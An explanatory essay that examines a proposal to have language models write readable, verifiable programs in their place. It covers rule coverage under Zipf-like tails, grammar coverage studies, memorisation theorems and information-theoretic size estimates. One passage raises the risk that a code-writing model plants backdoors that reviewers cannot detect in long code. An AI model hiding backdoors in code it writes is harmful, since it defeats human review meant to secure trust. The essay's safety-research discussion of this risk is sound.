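# Why open-ended language, dialogue and agentic tasks resist compression into compact programs

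## The proposal to have a language model write a readable program in its place

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from enormous amounts of text to produce more text. It can answer questions, write software, hold a conversation and, with access to tools, carry out long tasks on a computer. What it does with an input depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets automatically. An engineer can read the source code of ordinary software and work out what it will do with inputs no one has tried, but nobody can read an LLM's weights this way.

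That difference suggests a way to make AI easier to trust. The model writes an ordinary program that does the job, someone checks the program, and the program then runs without the model. This works well for some jobs. It mostly fails for open conversation and for loosely stated errands on a computer, for several separate reasons that people tend to lump together as "complexity".

Joar Skalse (2023) set out the plan in *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, a short post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. He called the post "a bit of a thought dump", and the comments contain about as much of the argument as the post itself.

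### Trusting a program without trusting its author

Anyone with the training can check a mathematical proof line by line, without relying on the honesty or competence of the mathematician who wrote it. But to know that a chess move is good, one has to be good at chess or trust the player's skill and motives. Skalse compares this difference to one in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Problems in the class NP may be very hard to solve, but a proposed solution is quick to check. Nobody knows of a comparable check for larger classes such as EXP.

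Many of the tasks people want AI to do resemble the chess move. Skalse mentions economic activity, engineering and politics, where a system might outperform humans and where humans would struggle to tell whether a particular output was right. Even where they could tell, automation loses much of its point if someone has to watch every step. If people don't check the outputs, they need other grounds for trusting the system, and researchers can look for these in two ways, both of them hard. They can examine the network itself, through interpretability (working out what its internal parts compute), red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour) or formal verification. Or they can try to understand the training process well enough to trust whatever it produces.

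Normally, stochastic gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts the weights after each batch of examples, produces a neural network, and the network produces the output. Skalse proposes that the network instead write a readable computer program, which then produces the output. In chess, for example, the network would write a chess program, people would study it, and the program would pick the move. People could then trust the move without trusting the network and without being able to judge the move themselves.

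Skalse's example is a medical advice system that nobody can talk into recommending homeopathy. After fine-tuning an LLM on human feedback and red-teaming it, developers can be reasonably sure they have such a system, but not very sure, because they cannot try every input and do not understand what the weights are doing. Skalse would instead have the LLM write an expert system, a program that reasons with if-then rules like those human experts write down. Reviewers might then establish that no input leads it to recommend homeopathy. In the simplest case, they would list every conclusion the rules can reach and check that homeopathy is not among them.

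The guarantee does rule out particular outputs, such as a recommendation of homeopathy, but a program that told every patient to "see a doctor" would also meet it. It doesn't cover the quality of the advice or how the patient's own words ("I've felt rotten since Tuesday") are turned into the list of symptoms that the rules expect. Skalse was "pretty sure" in 2023 that GPT-4 could already write a decent medical expert system with a little direction, but he reported no attempt.

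The plan also depends on reviewers catching whatever the network might hide in the code it writes. When a commenter asked how the plan helps if that network is unsafe, Skalse answered that its safety does not matter in theory but matters somewhat in practice, because people have to be able to get it to write the code without planting trojans or backdoors that they cannot detect. He expects this to be much easier than aligning an autonomous agent, since writing software does not require lasting goals. He may be right, but a backdoor is much harder to find in four million lines of code than in forty, so the safety argument depends partly on the program's length.

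### Length, coverage and open-endedness

A *compact program* is source code short enough for a person or a small team to read and check in full, such as a one-page function that calculates income tax from a table of bands.

The *description length* of a behaviour is the number of bits in the shortest program that reproduces it, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a tiny description length, because a one-line loop prints it, while the record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. For a behaviour f that gives an output for each input x, the definition is

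K(f) = min { |p| : U(p, x) = f(x) for every x },

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits and U is some fixed programming language. Switching to another language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two.

When simplicity is measured by code length, a program can be simple and still take very long to run, as Quintin Pope notes in a discussion of what counts as simple for a neural network. Chess is an extreme example. A program that contains the rules and searches every line of play to its end would fit on a few pages and play perfectly, but it would take far too long to be of use to a chess player. Any sensible claim about compact programs therefore has to include a limit on running time.

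*Coverage* is the share of real inputs that a set of rules handles correctly. If a mailroom's rules send 920 of 1,000 letters to the right department, their coverage is 92 percent. Common kinds of input affect coverage more than rare ones because every input received counts once.

An *open-ended task* is one where nobody can list the possible inputs and acceptable outputs in advance, such as replying to whatever a stranger on a train brings up.

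The relevant measure for Skalse's proposal is the length of the shortest program that does the task about as well as the LLM. He says in the comments that the program need not resemble the LLM internally, and that some loss of performance is acceptable in return for transparency. An exact copy would have to reproduce all the model's mistakes and its choice between "big" and "large" in every sentence, which could take a great deal of code that no user would miss. A proof that a model's exact behaviour has an enormous description length would therefore not refute the proposal.

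### Sorting a list, routing a ticket, holding a conversation

Once "larger" is defined, numerically or alphabetically for instance, two conditions completely specify sorting a list: no item in the output is larger than the one after it, and the output contains exactly the items of the input, repeats included. A dozen lines of code meet this specification for every list that fits in memory, and a student can prove that they do.

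The number of possible inputs is evidently not the obstacle. There are more than 10^192 different lists of ten 64-bit integers, yet a program to sort them is easy to write because one short rule covers every case. There are only 10^80 twenty-word messages from a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

Routing a support ticket is harder. Suppose a company has to send every customer message to one of twelve queues, such as billing, returns or lost passwords. A staff handbook can list the queues, define what belongs in each, and give a rule for messages that belong in two. A complete specification would also need a rule for deciding which definition applies to any wording a customer might use, and the handbook leaves that to the reader. For example, "You've taken the money again" is a complaint about a duplicate charge, but it contains none of the words "duplicate", "charge" or "billing".

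Still, the task has clear limits. The company can measure a program's coverage directly by comparing its choices with those staff made on old tickets. A wrong choice usually means one transfer. As with the guarantee about homeopathy, reviewers can prove that the program will never send a message outside the twelve queues, even if it picks the right queue only 80 percent of the time.

A complete specification of open conversation would have to define which replies are acceptable after every possible history of the exchange, and usually a great many are. If someone writes that her sister hasn't spoken to her since the wedding, the right reply might be sympathy, a question, advice, or even a joke if she has been joking herself. The choice depends on what she said earlier, what she probably wants, and knowledge about weddings and sisters that nobody has written out. Sensible judges could disagree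 about the same reply. A handbook for human staff can include the instruction "be tactful" because its readers already know what tact is, but a program built only from rules would need it spelled out.

### What exactly is in doubt

A program's coverage of a task is the share of inputs arriving in practice for which its output is acceptable by some fixed standard. The claim under test is that on open-ended tasks, no compact program that runs in a reasonable time comes close to the coverage of a large language model. In symbols, if M is the model and L is the greatest length that a small team can check in full, then every usable program P with |P| ≤ L has coverage well below that of M. The length of P counts any network it calls, including the weights, because otherwise a one-line program that forwards each message to an LLM would refute the claim.

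This is much weaker than the claim that no program can do these things, which is false because a language model is itself a program. It is a long one, made up of a modest amount of code for the arithmetic and a very large file of weights.

L is vague, since a team with a year can check a longer program than one person can in an afternoon. If the shortest adequate program were only twice as long as L, hiring more reviewers would solve the problem. The claim is interesting only if that program is orders of magnitude longer than L.

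Discussions of the proposal tend to conflate three questions: whether an adequate compact program exists, whether anyone could find it, and whether people could read it. The answer to all three is yes for sorting, but the answers differ for conversation.

Skalse says he does not know whether a readable, verifiable program could do the job of a chief executive, his test case for whether such programs exist. He adds that if none could, it would also be impossible to fully interpret a network that did the job. In a reply to a commenter, he doubts that "no interpretable program solves this task" even makes sense as a formal statement, and he takes seriously the possibility that anything can be made interpretable. Limiting the program's length does make the statement formal, but narrower than the one he was looking for, because short code can still be baffling.

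Another commenter under Skalse's post was far more pessimistic. The commenter pointed out that all known examples of intelligent behaviour come from brains and deep networks, which are large masses of optimised computation, and none comes from an expert system. This is good evidence about what evolution and gradient descent tend to produce, but weaker evidence about whether readable intelligent programs exist, since neither process selects for code that humans can read.

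A short program may also exist but be impractical to find. Encryption relies on this. A page or two of code and a 256-bit key can generate a long stream of digits, and someone who sees only the digits has no practical way to recover the key. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program, because no algorithm can compute the description length of every string. So a long, failed search does not show that no short program exists. Skalse grants that an interpretable program might be too difficult to find, even with help from powerful AI. He also grants that an LLM may be unable to write programs for everything it can do, just as people cannot. He calls this an empirical question.

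A commenter asked Skalse for a hard task on which an expert system would be more robust than a small network trained on GPT-4's outputs, and suggested that tasks such as paraphrasing or judging the sentiment of a text would not qualify, because edge cases would break the rules. Skalse had no example, but he thinks the main problem with hand-written systems was the labour they took. He notes that IBM's question-answering system Watson took a large team of experts four years, whereas a fleet of LLM programmers might put 1,000 subjective years into a problem over a weekend. That extra labour would help a great deal if an adequate program exists and is merely tedious to write, but not if the program is too long for anyone to check.

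Reinforcement learning can also automate the search for a program. *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a student project at Stanford, uses it to train a code-writing model to produce programs that imitate a given behaviour. The reward is the fraction of held-out test cases on which the program and the target agree, which is coverage measured on a sample. The project starts with known programs as targets, so the right answers can be computed exactly, and then reports that the method carries over to the behaviour of real LLMs. Success on known programs is encouraging evidence that the search works, but those targets are certain to have a solution in code, and it is still disputed whether conversation has a compact one.

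The commenters and Skalse come closest to agreeing about readability, but they also leave it the vaguest. One commenter, again using chess as the example, argued that strong play probably requires valuing some random-looking feature of a position simply because positions with that feature tend to win. The only explanation left in the end would be "well, on average this works well". Skalse accepts this, since people often give each other such advice, like starting a maze from the end, and all knowledge eventually rests on statistical regularities. He would accept even a large collection of simple heuristics, as long as they were intelligible. A further reply raised the question of what "understood" has to mean here, and suggested that for AI risk it may be enough to see that a rule isn't doing anything problematic.

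That standard is reasonable for one rule at a time, but less reassuring when ten thousand rules bear on the same reply. Each rule could be perfectly clear while nobody can predict what they will do together. The commenter who asked for an example shared this worry and asked whether Skalse had a way of writing rules that would stop them from interacting strangely. Skalse did not offer one. The amount of code adds to the difficulty. In *Constructability*, a later plan for building whole AI systems in plain code, Segerie and Gédéon (2024) concede that the code "might be huge".

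Skalse accepts a partly readable program as a fallback, since he thinks a competitive system in some domains will probably need a few parts that nobody can read. A commenter sketched a chess version that keeps a conventional search algorithm and has LLMs write perhaps 1,000 small Python functions. Each function detects one feature of a position, such as whether White has both bishops or whether three pawns stand in front of the king. A neural network then evaluates positions using those features. Because the network no longer has to detect them itself, it can presumably be smaller, though the commenter said that how much smaller is an empirical question. By the definition above, such a hybrid is compact only if the remaining network is also small enough to check.

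## Why the last cases cost the most rules

Hand-written rules raise a program's coverage fastest when they handle the most common requests first. The first few dozen rules in a customer-service program might handle a third of all messages. Each later rule takes about as long to write and check but handles a rarer kind of message than the one before it. How fast the gains in coverage shrink depends on what share of all messages the rare kinds make up together.

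### A million kinds of input

In most large collections of text, a few words are very common and most words are very rare. Zipf's law says that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. Richard Wallace relied on this law when he chose which inputs to write replies for in his rule-based chatbot A.L.I.C.E.

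Suppose that the requests reaching a program follow the same law, that there are a million kinds of request, and that each kind needs one rule. The k most common kinds then make up this share of all inputs:

C(k) = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000)

The denominator is about 14.39. For k = 1,000, the numerator is about 7.49, so a thousand rules cover 52 percent of inputs.

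| Rules written | Coverage | Inputs that the last rule handles |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 1 in 14,000 |
| 10,000 | 68% | 1 in 140,000 |
| 100,000 | 84% | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 487,000 | 95% | 1 in 7 million |
| 866,000 | 99% | 1 in 12 million |

The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k grows like the logarithm of k, so every tenfold increase in the number of rules adds 16 percentage points of coverage. If a team could check at most 10,000 rules, its program would fail on a third of its inputs.

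These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If frequency fell as 1/rank², ten rules would cover 94 percent of inputs and the tail would hardly matter. If it fell as 1/√rank, a thousand rules would cover only 3 percent. The million kinds are also an invented figure. Because the sum of 1/rank never stops growing, a thousand rules would cover 45 percent of inputs instead of 52 if there were ten million kinds. Zipf's law is well established for words but only a guess for requests, where it isn't obvious what counts as one kind. The most doubtful assumption is that every kind needs its own rule, since a good rule often handles thousands of kinds.

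### Ten steps in a row

A conversation or a computer task is a series of inputs. If a program handles each input with 95 percent probability, and its failures are independent, it has a 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, chance of completing ten steps without a failure. To complete all ten steps 95 percent of the time, it needs about 99.5 percent coverage per step. In the example with a million kinds, that takes roughly 930,000 rules.

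The 60 percent figure is only an illustration, because real failures are unlikely to be independent. The rules may fail at every turn for someone who writes in an unusual dialect and never fail for most other people. In the extreme case, all the failures occur in the same 5 percent of conversations and the other 95 percent go smoothly. The program may also recover from a single gap in its rules if it can ask the person to rephrase. But a wrong reply can provoke a puzzled or angry answer that the rules are even less likely to cover.

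The same thing happens inside a single sentence. A parser is a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, and one word or construction missing from its grammar can make it fail. Baldwin, Bender and colleagues (2004), in *Road-testing the English Resource Grammar over the British National Corpus*, tested a grammar that linguists at Stanford had been developing by hand since 1993. As they expected, the grammar covered a smaller share of longer sentences, because a longer sentence is more likely to contain something the grammar lacks.

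### General rules and their exceptions

Grammars are a good test of how far general rules can improve on one rule per case. A single rule, that a determiner followed by a noun makes a noun phrase, covers 100,000 phrases if the dictionary has ten determiners and 10,000 nouns. The English Resource Grammar had only 77 rules for combining words into phrases, along with 59 rules for word forms and about 10,500 dictionary entries. It typically parsed more than 80 percent of new text from the two areas its developers had worked on, appointment scheduling and e-commerce email.

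Baldwin and colleagues then ran the grammar on 20,000 strings, mostly sentences, from the written part of the British National Corpus, a broad collection of British English. Only 32 percent of the strings consisted entirely of words the grammar could handle. It parsed 57 percent of those, and 83 percent of the parsed strings had a correct analysis among the candidates, so about 15 percent of the whole sample got a correct analysis. Something other than the grammar still had to pick out the correct analysis, because sentences of 10 to 20 words had 64 analyses on average.

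The 15 percent figure makes the problem look worse than it was. The dictionary was small, and the grammar had no method for handling unknown words other than names and numbers. In another experiment, adding vocabulary by hand for 300 items from tourism brochures raised coverage above 90 percent. Baldwin and colleagues expected the vast majority of unknown words to fit categories already in the grammar. Filling in a dictionary is tedious, but Skalse hopes to hand this kind of work to LLMs.

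When every word in a sentence was in the grammar's dictionary and the grammar still failed, missing dictionary information accounted for 40 percent of the causes and missing constructions for 39 percent. The dictionary might list "table" as a noun, for example, but not as a verb. The missing constructions included some that nobody had considered, such as the one in "He's a hell of a nice guy". Constructions are harder to add than words, because a linguist has to devise an analysis for each one and make it compatible with the rest of the grammar.

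Idioms also limit what general rules can do. A program can't infer from "take" and "off" what it means for a plane to take off, and "off screen" lacks the determiner that ordinary grammar would require. Roughly 3,000 of the grammar's 10,500 dictionary entries were expressions of more than one word. Single nouns also differ in how they can be used. English speakers say both "a wine" and "much wine", but only "an aperitif", never "much aperitif". A general rule that ignores such differences accepts sentences no one would say and gives the parser more wrong analyses to rule out.

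A grammar that a program extracts from text shows the same tension. The Penn Treebank is a collection of English text in which human annotators have marked the structure of each sentence. A program can extract a grammar from it by recording each way a phrase divides into parts as a rule. If English had a modest, finite set of such rules, the number found should level off as the program processes more text. Krotov, Hepple and colleagues (1998), in *Compacting the Penn Treebank Grammar*, found no sign of this after more than a million words. The number of rules kept growing roughly as the square root of the amount of text, so finding twice as many rules took about four times as much text.

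Krotov and colleagues suspected that the large number of rules came more from the annotators than from the language. An annotator who is unsure about a phrase tends to leave out some of its brackets. "The cat and the dog" then produces a five-part rule, although two general rules would cover it: a determiner and a noun make a noun phrase, and two noun phrases joined by "and" also make a noun phrase. The researchers therefore went through the rules one at a time and deleted each one that the remaining rules could reproduce. This reduced 17,529 rules to 1,667, and the size of the reduced grammar appeared to approach a limit as they added more text.

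Deleting rules this way never makes a sentence impossible to parse, but in preliminary tests it made the parses far worse. Recall (the share of the correct phrases that the parser found) fell from 71 to 31 percent, and precision (the share of its proposed phrases that were correct) fell from 78 to 19 percent. Krotov and colleagues explain that some of the redundant rules held real information. In "She put the book on the table", the verb takes two separate things, a book and a place to put it. Without a rule for that pattern, the general rules can still parse the sentence, but only by treating "the book on the table" as one thing.

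A gentler method that also used each rule's frequency removed 58 percent of the grammar with no significant loss. Dropping every rule that occurred only once removed 53 percent and barely changed recall and precision. So the rare rules mattered much less than the example with a million kinds suggests. Some were probably annotation errors, and about 8,000 rules used once each account for very little of a million words of text. Still, the grammar needed over 6,000 rules to keep its accuracy, and at that size it missed nearly 30 percent of the phrases.

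General rules save a great deal of code on the regular part of a task, but each exception needs roughly its own rule, so the earlier sum applies to the list of exceptions. A task whose exceptions are few or very rare can have a short program even if its inputs vary endlessly.

### Why a learner has to memorise rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved a theorem about how rare cases affect a program that learns from examples. His model has N kinds of input, each with one correct label. It draws a frequency for each kind at random from a fixed list, independently of the others, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 1. A learning algorithm sees n labelled examples drawn at random, then labels new inputs. It does not know in advance how common each kind is.

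Write err(A) for the expected error of an algorithm A, and opt for the lowest expected error that any algorithm could achieve. Let M₁ be the number of training examples whose kind appears exactly once in the data and which A nevertheless labels wrongly after training. A special case of the theorem is

err(A) ≥ opt + τ₁ · E[M₁], where τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

and α is the frequency of a kind after rescaling. The fraction looks complicated, but τ₁ is just the expected frequency of a kind that has turned up once in n examples. Failing to learn such an example therefore costs as much, on average, as the share of future inputs that will be of the same kind. The full theorem adds similar terms for kinds that appear twice, three times and so on.

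Feldman works out a case with 50,000 kinds, 50,000 examples and frequencies that follow Zipf's law. There τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17 percent of the examples are the only one of their kind. An algorithm that got all of those wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points, to its error. If it guessed among ten equally common labels, it would get some right and add about 7 points, the figure Feldman gives. That is a large loss compared with the best possible error of about 15 percent.

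An algorithm can't avoid the loss by memorising only the rare examples that matter. A kind of example that makes up about one in 50,000 inputs is worth learning because it will probably come up again, while one that makes up one in a billion is not. But an algorithm that has seen each kind only once can't tell which is more common, so it has to learn both to reach near-optimal accuracy. Feldman counts an example as memorised if the algorithm labels it correctly after training on it but probably wouldn't have otherwise.

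The theorem matters only if the algorithm cannot work out the labels of rare kinds from everything else it has seen. Sorting a rare list, for example, doesn't require memorising it. The theorem therefore cannot settle whether conversation is full of arbitrary cases, but if it is, the theorem gives how much error results from ignoring them. For realistic data, where no two inputs are quite alike, Feldman needs a further assumption he calls coupling, which is that an algorithm that gets one example right is likely to get others of the same kind right. He also concludes that compressing a model can reduce its accuracy, and that the loss can be greatest for rare groups. A network can store thousands of odd cases in its weights, at a few bits per parameter, but a program short enough to read in full has little room for them.

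Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, looked for this effect in language tasks. They trained DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, to judge the sentiment of film reviews, decide whether one sentence follows from another, and sort questions by topic. For each training example, they estimated how much the model's confidence in the right label depended on that example's presence in the training data.

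The examples with the highest scores tended to be unusual. Negative reviews that the model had to memorise often began with praise. On average, 36 percent of their phrases were positive, compared with 23 percent in negative reviews as a whole. In the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, one heavily memorised example depended on knowing that an iPod is an MP3 player, a pairing that occurred only once in the training data.

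The effect on accuracy was small, though. Removing the most memorised 30 percent of the film reviews and retraining lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, while removing a random 30 percent lowered it by 0.70. This fits Feldman's theory, but suggests that accuracy depends only partly on the tail. DistilBERT had already learned a lot of English before this training, and the reviews had only two possible labels. Zheng and Jiang did not test open-ended writing, where a model can get much more wrong.

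### Matching a language model with word counts

One can also measure how often simple rules reproduce a language model's choices. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) compared these choices with rules that look up n-grams, or short sequences of tokens, in the training text. After "the tired dog", one rule might look up what usually follows those exact words, another might ignore "tired", and a third might allow any word in its place. There are 378 such rules with up to seven tokens of context.

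For a model with 160 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, the best rule and the model had the same top choice for 78.9 percent of tokens. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 67.7 percent. At first sight, a few hundred readable rules seem able to reproduce most of a small model's predictions.

But Nguyen chose the best rule for each token by comparing the rules' predictions with the model's. Running the rules without the model would require another way to choose among them. A single fixed rule, which uses the longest stretch of preceding text (up to seven tokens) that occurs in the training data, agreed with the model only 56.7 percent of the time on the stories and 43.9 percent on Wikipedia. Part of the difference comes from the greater variety of rules, and part comes from choosing a rule after seeing the model's prediction.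 Even with only plain stretches of preceding text, choosing the length this way raises agreement on the stories from 56.7 to 65.2 percent. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions of the model's predictions, not explanations, because they don't predict which rule will fit.

Not every disagreement is an error, but agreement on most tokens means little by itself, because the remaining tokens may be the ones that determine the sentence's main point. Nguyen thinks that writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request clearly takes more than looking up short sequences.

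The rules are also short only because the information they use is stored elsewhere. Each one fits on a line but draws on counts from the whole training text, which was 480 million tokens for the stories and 4.4 billion for Wikipedia. Infini-gram, a tool by Liu and colleagues, takes this approach much further by counting sequences of any length in a collection of a trillion tokens. Its basic prediction rule is also simple, since it only finds the longest match for the preceding text and looks up what came next.

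*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) uses infini-gram to count sequences in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of mostly English text. A model built on such counts is transparent in that anyone can look up the evidence behind a prediction. But reading even one percent of the Pile would take a person about ten years without a break. The counts add to the program's length, as a network's weights would.

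Michaelov and colleagues studied more than 1,400 snapshots of language models in training, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Three quantities explained up to 98 percent of the variance in the probabilities that the models gave to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how close its meaning is to that of its context. This is good evidence that much of what language models do from word to word is regular. It is weaker evidence for a compact program, because the first two quantities rely on counts from the training text and the third on a large table of numerical word meanings learned by another network. A formula can also get the probabilities of ordinary words nearly right without being able to hold a conversation.

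### Rare facts

Language models also have trouble with the tail. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000.

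Two checks suggest that rare questions are not inherently harder. People who could see the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents.

Bigger models did better on rare facts, but the improvement with size was slow. Extending the trend for BLOOM, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents (their introduction gives 10^15). Gathering more text also seemed unlikely to help much, because facts that were rare in one large collection were usually rare in the others. These results concern models from 2022 and earlier, and the estimate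 assumes that only size changes. Kandpal and colleagues suggested other remedies, such as training for longer on the same text.

The remedy they found most promising was retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the question before the model answers. GPT-Neo models given three paragraphs from Wikipedia did better on every kind of question, especially those about rare facts. The search still worked slightly less well for rare facts than for common ones.

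This is encouraging for anyone who wants readable programs, at least where facts are concerned. The encyclopedia is still long, but an editor can check an entry without working out how it will interact with thousands of others, and can correct it without retraining anything. In these tests, though, a neural network still had to read the question and work out the answer from the paragraphs.

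## How large a program for language would have to be

Even if every fact were in a searchable encyclopedia, a program would still have to interpret the question, and nobody knows how short that program could be. Information theory gives rough estimates, because a program can't be shorter than the information it has to contain.

### Counting programs

Suppose a shop sells 1,000 products and has decided arbitrarily, for each one, whether customers may return it. There are 2^1,000 possible return policies, and a program that answers correctly for every product has to single out one of them. A program is a string of bits, and there are only 2^1,000 − 1 strings shorter than 1,000 bits. At least one policy therefore has no program shorter than 1,000 bits, and fewer than one policy in 500 has a program of 990 bits or less. In general, if a behaviour is one of 2^K equally likely possibilities, its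 program will almost certainly need about K bits.

The argument depends on the decisions being arbitrary. If the shop refuses returns on food and underwear and accepts everything else, the program needs only a couple of lines and a list of product categories. So counting shows that almost all policies need long programs, but not that any particular policy does. Language lies somewhere between arbitrary decisions and simple rules like this one, and counting alone can't show where.

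Mathematical proof can't settle how large the program must be either. Gregory Chaitin proved that every consistent system of axioms has a limit, and the system cannot prove that any specific string needs a program longer than that limit. Otherwise, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one showing that some string needs a million bits, and then print that string. The string would then have a description much shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the proof.

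An upper limit on description length is easier to prove than a lower one, because writing a working program proves that the description length is at most the length of that program. The argument that conversation has no compact program therefore has to rely on estimates, and one good short program would refute it.

### Theorems about prediction

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, asked whether a simple program could be a very powerful predictor. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), a predictor reads a sequence of zeros and ones and guesses the next digit. It has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that if a predictor p can learn every sequence with a description length of up to n bits, then

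K(p) ≥ n − c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p. The proof takes any predictor and builds a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. The predictor gets every digit wrong, yet the program for that sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, because all it does is run the predictor and flip the answer. Every predictor thus fails on some sequence about as simple as itself.

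Legg's theorem holds even with unlimited computing time and data. But it requires the predictor to succeed on every sequence up to the limit, including those built to defeat it, and people don't choose their words to contradict a particular program. Legg also proved that one short, fixed predictor can learn any sequence that a computer can generate reasonably quickly, which includes anything a language model writes. This predictor runs all programs up to a certain length and follows the first one that fits the digits so far. It is useless in practice, because after 100 digits it would have more than 10^30 programs to run. Still, it shows that Legg's theorem alone doesn't rule out a short program for language. The limit on running time is a stronger reason to expect that such a program must be large.

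Legg also shows that above some value of n, which he puts at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language, no one can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to n, even though such predictors exist. This theorem applies only to proofs of general predictive power, which reviewers don't need in order to show that a medical program never recommends homeopathy.

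Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, studied a task a little more like language. Each of many speakers has a fixed string of d random digits. A training example gives a speaker's number and the beginning of that speaker's string, cut off at a random point. Later the learner sees another beginning from one of the speakers and has to supply the next digit. Many speakers appear only once in training, and since the test string can be cut off anywhere, the learner has to keep that whole example. By contrast, Feldman's theorem concerned only the labels of rare examples, which may take a few bits each.

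For a single speaker and digits without errors, the learner has to store at least

(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε)) bits.

Here (d + 1)/2 is the average length of an example, ε is the amount by which the learner's error rate exceeds the best possible, and h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) measures the uncertainty of an event with probability q. A learner that falls one percentage point short of the best possible accuracy must store 86 percent of the example. Brown and colleagues show that, over n examples of d bits each, a near-optimal learner must store a constant fraction of all nd bits, whatever algorithm it uses.

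They assume that the speakers' strings are independent. They admit this is a significant simplification for natural language, but expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it. The guarantee also depends on the amount of data relative to the number of speakers. If there are as many examples as speakers, and all speakers are equally common, about 37 percent of the examples are the only one from their speaker. With far more data, there are no such examples and the guarantee weakens.

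Another of their tasks is more favourable to compact programs. Each group of examples shares a few fixed features among many random ones, and the learner has to work out which group a new example belongs to. With one example per group, it can't tell which features are fixed, so it has to keep information about nearly all of them. Someone who knew the fixed features could write an accurate model that is exponentially smaller. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) also links the need to memorise to having just one relevant example.

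Some of what a language model stores may therefore be unnecessary detail that training could not identify as such, and a better-informed programmer could leave it out. But birthplaces and idioms look more like the speakers' random strings, which have no shorter description no matter how much data the learner sees.

### The learner is short, but the data are not

The code that trains a language model is short enough for one person to read. Anyone who runs it again on the same text, with the same random choices, gets the same model, so it might seem that the model has a short description after all. But that description has to include the text:

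K(model) ≤ |training code| + |training text| + |random choices| + c.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk and is trained on about 7 terabytes of text. A recipe for the model that included this text would be about 200 times longer than the weights. Reviewers who read only the training code would learn how the model acquires its behaviour but not what that behaviour is. The same is true of a short program that starts out empty and learns from its users, because its behaviour will depend on what it learns after the review.

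By contrast, a network can learn chess purely from games against itself, and the rules of chess fit on a page. Those rules, the training code and a short generator for the random choices are enough to reproduce the network exactly, so its description length is small even though its weights fill a large file and nobody can read them. A short description therefore doesn't guarantee a readable program. No page of rules generates the training data for language, because those data are what millions of people happened to write.

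### Bits in a speaker and bits in a network

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, roughly estimated how much information an adult English speaker has learned about the language. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, within a range of 0.8 to 40.8 million. Word meanings account for 12 million of these. They estimate 400,000 bits for the sounds of 40,000 words and idioms, 80,000 for a rough sense of how common each word is, and only 697 for syntax.

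The figure for meanings comes from treating each meaning as a region in a space. Learning the word "accordion" narrows the possibilities from the whole space to a small region, even if the speaker isn't sure whether that region includes concertinas. Mollica and Piantadosi used the distances between nouns in WordNet, a database of word meanings, to estimate that this narrowing takes about one bit for each dimension of the space. They assumed 300 dimensions, and 40,000 words × 300 bits gives 12 million bits.

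*How much information is in a language?*, a commentary on the estimate, welcomes the attempt but finds its assumptions unconvincing, and notes that everything except the word meanings would fit in 62 kilobytes. For a programmer, the main problem is that the bits only select among possibilities the learner can already represent. The clearest example is the lower estimate for word meanings, about 554,000 bits, which assumes that children are born with 40,000 concepts and only have to match each one to a word. A programmer would have to write those concepts into the program. The 697 bits estimated for syntax would fill less than two lines of code, but the English Resource Grammar needed far more code and still failed on many sentences. The estimate also leaves out what people know about the world. Mollica and Piantadosi cite Thomas Landauer's older estimate of around a billion bits for the working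 capacity of human memory as a whole.

Researchers can measure a network's capacity directly. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on short biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birth date and an employer. They then calculated how many bits a model needed to reproduce the facts as accurately as it did. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, across a wide range of sizes and designs. Those trained on each fact 100 times stored 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together.

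When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the drop to a factor of 2.

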